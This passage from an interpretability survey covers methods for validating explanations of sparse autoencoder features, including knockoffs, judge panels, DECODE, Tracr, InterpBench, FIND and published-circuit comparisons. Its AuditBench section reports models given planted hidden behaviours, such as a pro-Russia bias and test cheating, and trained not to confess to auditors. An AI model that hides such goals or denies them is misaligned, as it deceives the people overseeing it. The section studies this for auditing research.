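Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controls false discoveries among features instead of explanations. The method creates an artificial copy of each feature, called a knockoff, which has the same correlations with the other features but no further information about the label. A classifier then learns to predict the label from the real features and the copies together. If βⱼ is the classifier's weight on feature j and β̃ⱼ its weight on the copy, the feature's score is

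Wⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|

A feature that tells the classifier nothing new is equally likely to have a positive or a negative score. The number of scores at or below −t therefore estimates how many useless features have scores of t or more. The method chooses the smallest t for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

Enkhbayar applied this to the 512 most active features of an SAE on Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled as positive or negative. With q = 0.1, 129 features passed.

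Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations, but failing the test doesn't show that. The method tests whether a feature adds information beyond the other 511, so it may drop two good sentiment features because each duplicates the other. The guarantee also holds only if the copies match the real distribution of activations. The study generated them as if activations were normally distributed, which is a poor approximation for SAE features that are usually zero. The method also tests only whether a feature is associated with the label, not whether the model uses it.

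### Screening before an intervention

Controlling false discoveries in observational data doesn't show which features are worth intervening on. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* gives an example in which Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak". An observational method that used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure selected 39 features for the task. Removing the top-ranked one barely changed the probability of "Turkish", but removing the 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. The researchers picked this example after their main analysis, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

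One proposal is to add a fast screen between the observational and causal stages. The screen estimates a feature's effect by multiplying the planned change in its activation by the gradient, the same approximation that Tanyel and Ayvaz used for swaps. One backward pass per prompt is enough to estimate the effect of every feature, whereas real ablations require a separate run for each feature.

Across four combinations of model and SAE, the gradient predicted the direction of an ablation's effect in 91–97% of the cases that had any effect, while a probe did so in only 17–35%. This comparison was probably easy for the gradient to win, because the probe read only the last token and predicted no change for features that were active elsewhere. The researchers selected features on 7,063 prompts and evaluated them on another 1,755. On the second set, removing features chosen by gradient had larger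 average effects than removing those chosen by correlation or by a probe.

A filter could use this screen to decide which ablations to run first. The filter shouldn't reject explanations based on the gradient alone, because the estimate is reliable only for small changes, and a feature with a small effect in one task may matter in another.

### When agreement reflects shared errors

Another way to reduce mistakes is to ask several models and keep the explanations on which they agree. The benefit depends on how often they make the same mistakes. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth about

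k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), φ was 0.39 for a panel of nine language models, so the panel was worth only about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of roughly 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. Their mistakes also had a pattern: about half of the errors on these items came from choosing the label "contradiction", which was right for only 16.5% of all items.

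That experiment didn't involve explanations of features, for which the correlation could be higher or lower. Explainers are also more likely to agree because they often see similar excerpts. If a feature tracks sentence length but its excerpts all come from contracts, three explainers may well agree on "legal language". Testing the feature on long sentences about gardening would be more useful than adding a fourth explainer.

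### Consensus and human review in DECODE

Kim and colleagues built DECODE, a system that combines consensus between models with human review. They used it on all 16,384 features of an SAE for Gemma-2-9B. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each explained every feature. Each explanation received fuzzing, detection and embedding scores, for a total of nine scores per feature.

To measure consensus, the system splits the explanations into phrases and groups similar ones. Each explainer has one vote, divided equally among its phrases. If group k has a total of Vₖ votes from Eₖ of the N explainers, then

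consensus = (1/N) Σₖ Vₖ (Eₖ − 1)/(N − 1)

Suppose all three explainers write "plural nouns" and one adds "in algebra". The shared group has 2.5 votes, and the addition isn't counted because only one explainer wrote it. The consensus is 2.5/3, or 0.83. Without "in algebra", the consensus would be 1, even if the feature is active only in algebra. Ranking explanations by consensus can therefore favour vague ones.

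DECODE uses consensus as evidence for a human reviewer, not as a rule for accepting explanations. The reviewer first compares pairs of similar features, then decides whether each feature's explanations are adequate, and then identifies the cause of any failure. Three experts each spent about two hours labelling 138 to 168 items, and classifiers extended their decisions to every feature.

| Category | Meaning | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
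|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | 57 | 18 | 42 |
| Well-explained | The explanations capture the pattern | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| Missed syntax | The explanations miss a surface pattern, such as a word ending | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Missed context | The explanations miss a topic, domain or tone | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Noisy activation | The active excerpts have no coherent pattern | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |

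To check the labels, one of the researchers and Claude Opus 4.8 independently labelled the 233 features that at least one expert had assigned to a final category. The researcher then settled the answers. Kim and colleagues compared the experts with a rule that used only automatic thresholds. They used macro-F1, the average F1 score across the five categories, which gives rare categories as much weight as common ones. The automatic rule scored 0.36, the individual experts 0.37 to 0.41, and the three experts together 0.62.

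The rule and the individual experts had similar scores but made different errors. The rule recognised only 10% of noisy features and labelled 58% of them as well-explained, while the experts recognised 67% to 87%. But the experts missed more of the well-explained features. The rule was lenient because its default threshold for a good explanation was an average score of 0.35, below the 0.5 expected by chance on each metric. With a stricter threshold, it might have caught more of the noisy features.

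The group's 0.62 also doesn't measure the accuracy of the full set of labels, because every feature in this test had a label from at least one expert, whereas classifiers supplied nearly all of the 16,384 labels in the table. On the test features, each expert's labels scored 0.60 to 0.65, while the classifiers' labels scored 0.23 to 0.29. The test probably understates the classifiers' accuracy, because the system was designed to send ambiguous features to the experts. Still, the counts in the table are rough estimates, especially for the two "missed" categories, where the experts disagreed most.

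Human reviewers can also adopt the models' errors. One expert, who usually read the consensus phrases before the excerpts, later reversed three decisions that the researchers attribute to anchoring. The other two experts formed their own interpretations first and didn't show this problem. A filter with a human stage should therefore show reviewers the excerpts before the explanations. At $2.20 per explanation, reviewing the 1,890 that remain in the worked example would cost about $4,200, compared with $22,000 for all 10,000.

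### The five-stage methodology

*From Correlation to Cause* sets out a broader procedure, which starts before anyone has written an explanation:

1. Probe design: write down the hypotheses and what would count as success or failure.
2. Feature extraction: find candidate features.
3. Causal validation: test them with interventions.
4. Robustness testing: repeat the tests on different kinds of prompt.
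5. Deployment integration: combine the features with other safeguards and measure the error rates.

The study applied all five stages to GPT-2's choice between two names, using a small SAE with 1,024 features. Removing one of the ten most selective name features reduced the right name's lead by an average of 0.89 on the original prompts but 0.42 on reworded ones, although the features' activations were only 10–20% lower. On names that the SAE hadn't seen in training, three other features were the most active. A filter should therefore repeat the intervention on new prompts, not just check that the feature is still active.

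It is also safer to treat the observational score as a minimum requirement than to use it to rank features for the causal stage. The more selective features tended to have smaller effects, although with only ten features this could be chance. The fifteen features that the study interpreted as carrying names accounted for only 31% of the variance in the activations, against 99.7% for the whole SAE. Accurate explanations of all fifteen would still leave most of the variance unexplained.

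The evidence from the deployment stage is weaker. The example is a hypothetical customer-service system that sometimes addresses a reply to the wrong person. Monitoring the features is estimated to cut the expected cost per 1,000 queries from $1,000 to $8.96, but this estimate is based on assumed costs. The tests also compared prompts in which a name was the right answer with prompts that didn't contain the name, so a feature can pass by detecting the name without detecting that the model has chosen the wrong person.

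### When a rejected explanation belongs to a real feature

An explanation can fail because the feature has no consistent meaning or because the explainer missed the meaning. *FADE* separated these causes by having different models explain the same SAE's features. Average purity was 0.35 with a one-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.73 with GPT-4o. This difference came from the explanations.

More specific features can also be harder to explain. When the researchers moved from an SAE with about 16,000 features to one with 65,000, average clarity fell from 0.57 to 0.46. They suspect the larger SAE divides concepts more finely, so an explainer has more trouble identifying the exact one. A filter that rejected every feature with a low score might remove the most specific ones.

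Before attributing a poor explanation to the feature itself, a tester can try a stronger explainer, show the explainer excerpts from the whole activation range, or ask for a description of the feature's effects. If the excerpts have an obvious pattern that the explanations omit, the problem is the explainer. If a description captures the main pattern but the feature is also strongly active on unrelated text, the feature probably has several meanings, and a better explanation would have to list them. If people and several explainers find no pattern, the feature may be noise, but Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their "noisy" category may include features that have several meanings or whose role is clear only in the output.

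Some faults appear only when the tester compares features. One expert using DECODE found a feature active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. Each feature could have a faithful explanation, but the two features divided the words arbitrarily. Retraining the SAE might fix that split, which new explanations would leave in place.

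The check itself can also be wrong. *FADE*'s faithfulness measure gives a higher score to a feature that makes a concept more common in the output, so a feature that suppresses the concept can score zero. In the Turkey example, the 23rd feature suppressed the answer, since removing it made "Turkish" more likely. An ablation can miss a feature that the model uses if another feature carries the same information.

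A filter should therefore reject the explanation but keep the feature and record it as unexplained. Researchers who deleted the feature and then searched for circuits among the rest could miss part of the mechanism.

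## How is the filter itself validated?

A filter can mistakenly keep false explanations or reject true ones. Counting either kind of mistake requires knowing which explanations are true, and nobody knows that for an ordinary language model. That is why the pass rates in the worked example had to be assumptions.

Researchers use four substitutes for the missing answers:

| Substitute | What a good result shows | How a bad filter could still do well |
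|---|---|---|
| Models and functions with known answers | The filter separates true from false explanations in those cases | Ordinary models are harder to explain |
| Human ratings | People who read the same text reach similar verdicts | People make the same mistakes as the scorer |
| Published findings | The filter keeps explanations that match those of experts | The explainer has memorised the findings, or the experts were wrong |
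| Practical use | The explanations it keeps help someone to steer, edit or predict a model | The benefit comes from something other than the explanation |

### Models compiled from programs

One way to know the right explanation of a model is to build the model from that explanation. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. The programs are written in RASP, a language with two main kinds of operation. An elementwise operation changes the value at each position separately, as a feed-forward layer does. A select-aggregate operation picks out certain positions and averages their values, as an attention head does.

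One program computes what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For the input "xacx", an elementwise operation marks each "x", which gives 1, 0, 0, 1. A select-aggregate operation then averages the marks up to each position, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Tracr compiles such a program in six steps:

1. Draw the program as a graph with a node for each operation.
2. List the values that each operation could produce.
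3. Translate each operation into a feed-forward block or an attention block.
4. Assign the blocks to layers, so that each block comes after those it depends on.
5. Give every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, and connect the blocks.
6. Write out the weight matrices.

The compiled model's residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, one marks each x and one holds the fractions. "This dimension marks each x" is therefore a correct explanation of the marking dimension by construction.

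Tracr models are a poor test of a filter. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most of a Tracr model's weights and activations are zero, and that its features never overlap. A filter tested only on such models would never be tried on a polysemantic unit. The team therefore trained new networks to implement the same circuits with more natural weights.

Their method builds on interchange interventions. During training, they swap a variable in the program and the matching component in the network, and penalise the network if its answer differs from the program's. This alone doesn't stop components outside the circuit from affecting the answer. Their stricter version also swaps these components and penalises the network if its answer changes. They trained their 16 main models until both kinds of swap gave the right result every time on validation data.

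InterpBench has 86 models. In the example shown, the weights are distributed much like those of an ordinarily trained network. When the researchers removed the components that an automated circuit search had rejected, the models also responded more like ordinary networks than Tracr models did. The benchmark can separate methods that earlier tests could not. A search method called ACDC outperformed one called subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004), although an earlier comparison on fewer tasks had found no significant difference.

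Even these known answers are slightly uncertain. When Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with zeros, some components outside the circuits affected the output. They acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely correct, though zeroing activations is an unreliable intervention. Each model is also very small and performs only one task.

InterpBench suggests treating its benchmark as a worst case, meaning that a method that fails on it won't give faithful results in the most advanced models. This seems too strong. Training left the benchmark's networks with very small gradients, which may explain why two gradient-based methods did badly. Such a method could still work on an ordinary model.

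Success on these models may not carry over to others either. HyVE's benchmark uses 84 of them, and its results didn't predict which language model would do best on the addition circuit in Llama 3 8B.

### Functions with known descriptions

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) tests descriptions without a circuit. Its benchmark has over 2,000 functions that an explainer can run on any input but can't look inside. Some imitate features. For example, one returns a high value for "car" and "bus" and a low one for "boat". Others imitate factual recall, sometimes with an exception. One of these returns the capital of each country but "undefined" for those in South America.

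A judge model scores a description by picking which of three input-output pairs fits it, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. The best agent, which used GPT-4, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. GPT-4's typical mistake was to describe a function's general behaviour and miss local exceptions. That mistake is still worth testing for, although GPT-4 is long out of date.

The judge's test can also miss an omitted exception. Only two of the ten test items come from the exceptional region, so a description that leaves it out can still get the other eight right. The test is also lenient in general. For functions that alter strings of letters, GPT-4's descriptions succeeded 82% of the time, but the code it wrote to reproduce the same functions succeeded only 23% of the time. Some of that gap may come from coding errors, but the researchers also note that the judge's test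 is more forgiving of vague or slightly inaccurate descriptions.

Researchers could use FIND to test a filter more directly. They would submit each true description along with a copy that leaves out the exception, and count how often the filter rejects only the copy.

### Planted behaviours

Auditing games provide known answers for testing explanations of whole behaviours, because the researchers plant the behaviours themselves. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it. They then trained each resulting model not to confess, using two methods separately, which produced 56 models.

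An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten final guesses, succeeding if any was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The most helpful tool, which used another model to write varied passages for the investigated model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or changed activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by about 4 percentage points on models with the more robust training against confession.

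These success rates don't measure how often explanations are wrong. An agent that makes nine wrong guesses and one right one still succeeds, but a filter is supposed to remove the nine wrong ones. A guess that doesn't match the planted quirk can't safely be counted as false, because the original Llama model may have quirks that nobody planted.

The agent's skill also affects the result. In a model that cheated on programming tests, one SAE feature was for the input format of competitive programming problems. The agents saw this clue but asked general questions about puzzles and code. They didn't find the cheating, but that is not evidence that the feature's label was wrong.

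The training method made a large difference. Average success across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest, even though both groups used the same base model and the same 14 behaviours. Results from one kind of planted behaviour may therefore be a poor guide to behaviours that arise in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that narrow training may leave traces that are unusually easy to read. It would be safer to test a filter on several kinds of planted behaviour and report the worst result as well as the average.

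### Human ratings

Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate how well 81 explanations fitted 700 excerpts, with at least five excerpts per feature. The four-point scale ran from explanations unrelated to the text to those that described the activation of the tokens. The rank correlation between these ratings and the automated scores was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation, 0.59 for detection, 0.34 for surprisal and 0.32 for embedding. With only 81 explanations, the differences among the first three could easily be due to chance, but the gap between them and the last two is less likely to be.

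This is a good reason to use fuzzing as a cheap replacement for human ratings, but it is weaker evidence that either is right. People who see the same excerpts as the scorer can make the same mistake, as in the "legal language" example. A high rank correlation also doesn't validate a threshold, because a scorer that rates every explanation too highly could still put them all in the right order.

People's judgements are more useful when they know the right answer. Khan and colleagues had two people compare 68 of HyVE's component descriptions with the correct ones. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.83 between the two people and 0.76 between the people and the language models that normally did the marking. A judge only has to decide whether two descriptions mean the same thing in this task, so language models can probably do most of the marking in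 tests with known answers.

Few studies have asked people about faithfulness. Feldhus and Kopf's survey lists seven studies with human evaluation and classifies only one as measuring faithfulness. The others measured qualities such as correctness, readability and plausibility.

### Published findings

Researchers can also check whether an automated system reaches the same conclusions as published research. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) did this for six circuit tasks, including the choice between Mary and John in two models. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 received the components of each circuit, ran experiments on them, described what each did and grouped those with the same role. GPT-5 then matched the agent's descriptions to the experts'.

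The agent did fairly well but didn't consistently match the experts. A simpler system, which wrote its descriptions in one pass from a fixed set of results, did about as well. The comparison scored only final answers, so it didn't account for the agent's use of about 14 tool calls per component to test and refine its hypotheses.

Memorisation is a more serious problem. When the researchers asked Claude about the Mary and John circuit without letting it run any experiments, it listed the attention heads and their roles. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the published account. Claude's recall would have been easy to miss, because it never mentioned recognising the task during its analysis and seldom used the original paper's terms. In another task, the model has to remember which object is in which box. Claude said it didn't know the circuit for this task, but it often guessed a mechanism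 similar to the published one.

To find out how much the systems relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results of the experiments on the Mary and John circuit:

corrupted result = (1 − α) × real result + α × scrambled result

Accuracy hardly changed until α exceeded 0.7, then dropped substantially. The drop means that memory can't fully explain the systems' performance. At lower values of α, either the systems used memory to make up for missing information, or they could still detect the real pattern despite the noise.

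The experts' labels may also be wrong. One attention head in Pythia-160M was labelled a "previous-token head", but on 150 examples of general text it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. The label could still be right for the prompts that the experts studied, although the agent hadn't consistently found the pattern in its experiments either. In the box task, experts had labelled 40 heads as "value fetchers", which find the right object and copy it. Over 500 prompts, one of these heads attended most to the right object 90% of the time and another only 2% of the time. A filter that rejected the second head's label would score lower when compared with the experts, even though the rejection was probably correct.

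Haklay and colleagues propose a measure that needs no expert labels. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly affect the model. The researchers separately exchange the weights that determine where a head looks and those that determine what it copies. They measure how much each exchange changes the next-token probabilities, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 if nothing changes. The distance between two heads is the average of the two results:

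d = ½ (J_look + J_copy)

They then calculate a silhouette score for the groups. If a head's average distance is a to the rest of its own group and b to the nearest other group, its score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A positive score means that the head is closer to its own group. These are the average scores for five of the tasks:

| Task | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent's groups | One-pass system's groups |
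|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Colours of objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

All the systems beat random grouping, but the experts' groups usually did best. In four of the five tasks, groupings with higher scores tended to match the experts' more closely, with rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.74. For Pythia-160M, the correlation was only 0.03.

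The measure scores only the groups, not their labels, so a group of heads that all copy names would score just as well with the label "punctuation". A filter could use it to catch a description that covers heads with different functions, but not to confirm that a description is right.

### Steering, editing and prediction

If an explanation correctly describes a feature's effects, it should help someone produce those effects. The evidence from steering is mixed. *AxBench* (2025) found that even simple baselines steer models better than SAEs do. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) partly rebuts this result, using a supervised method to select and label the features. SAEs then came close to LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights, but did not beat it. Poor selection and labelling may therefore explain part of the earlier failure.

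*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) found a Kendall correlation of about 0.30 between the interpretability and steering scores of SAEs. Without ties, this would mean that the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering in 65% of pairs. The correlation weakened, and sometimes turned negative, as more features were active at once. These scores are for whole SAEs, so they are only indirect evidence about individual explanations.

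Steering can also fail when the explanation is right, because some features may be harder to steer than others. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) used only the SAE's decoder directions to predict how much steering a feature would need, with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.82 depending on the conditions. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) controls for the possibility that the concept would have appeared in the text anyway. It compares the steered model with an unmodified model and with one steered in a random direction of the same size, and counts only the increase beyond the higher of these two baselines. Scoring the same steered text against a wrong label would also test the explanation itself.

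There is less evidence on editing and prediction, and it is not encouraging. In tests by Korznikov and colleagues, an SAE with random parts worked as well for editing a model's answers as a fully trained one. Karvonen and colleagues found that tools for reading activations did not help predict the effects of changing a prompt. None of these studies compared explanations that had passed several checks with explanations that had failed them, so it is still unclear whether filtered explanations are more useful than simple baselines.

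### The error rate after filtering

These studies also did not measure how many of the explanations that pass a combined filter are wrong. Khan and colleagues came closest because they had both known answers and a causal test. But their scores cover every component, including those for which HyVE never confirmed a hypothesis. Scoring the confirmed explanations separately would give an error rate for that one test.

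A reliable estimate requires a fairly large benchmark. If 100 explanations survived a filter and 10 were false, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate would run from about 5% to 18%. HyVE's benchmark has only 163 components before any filtering.

The error rate also depends on how many explanations were true to begin with. In the worked example, 30% were true at the start and 11% of the survivors were false. If only 10% had been true at the start, the same filter would have left odds of

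1/9 × 80/30 × 70/10 ≈ 2.1

and about a third of the survivors would have been false. A validation study should therefore report how many true explanations pass and how many false ones do, as well as the error rate among the survivors. Anyone who applies those results to an ordinary model still has to estimate the share of true explanations at the start, and assume that the pass rates stay the same.

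Testers can measure part of this in an ordinary model by writing explanations they know to be false. If tests show that a feature is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", the tester can submit "active on every 'stop'" and see whether the filter rejects it. Repeating this for many features would show how often the filter accepts explanations that are too broad. Shuffled explanations would be too easy to reject for this purpose. The method can't show how many true explanations the filter wrongly rejects, and the filter may be better or worse at catching mistakes that testers didn't think to plant.
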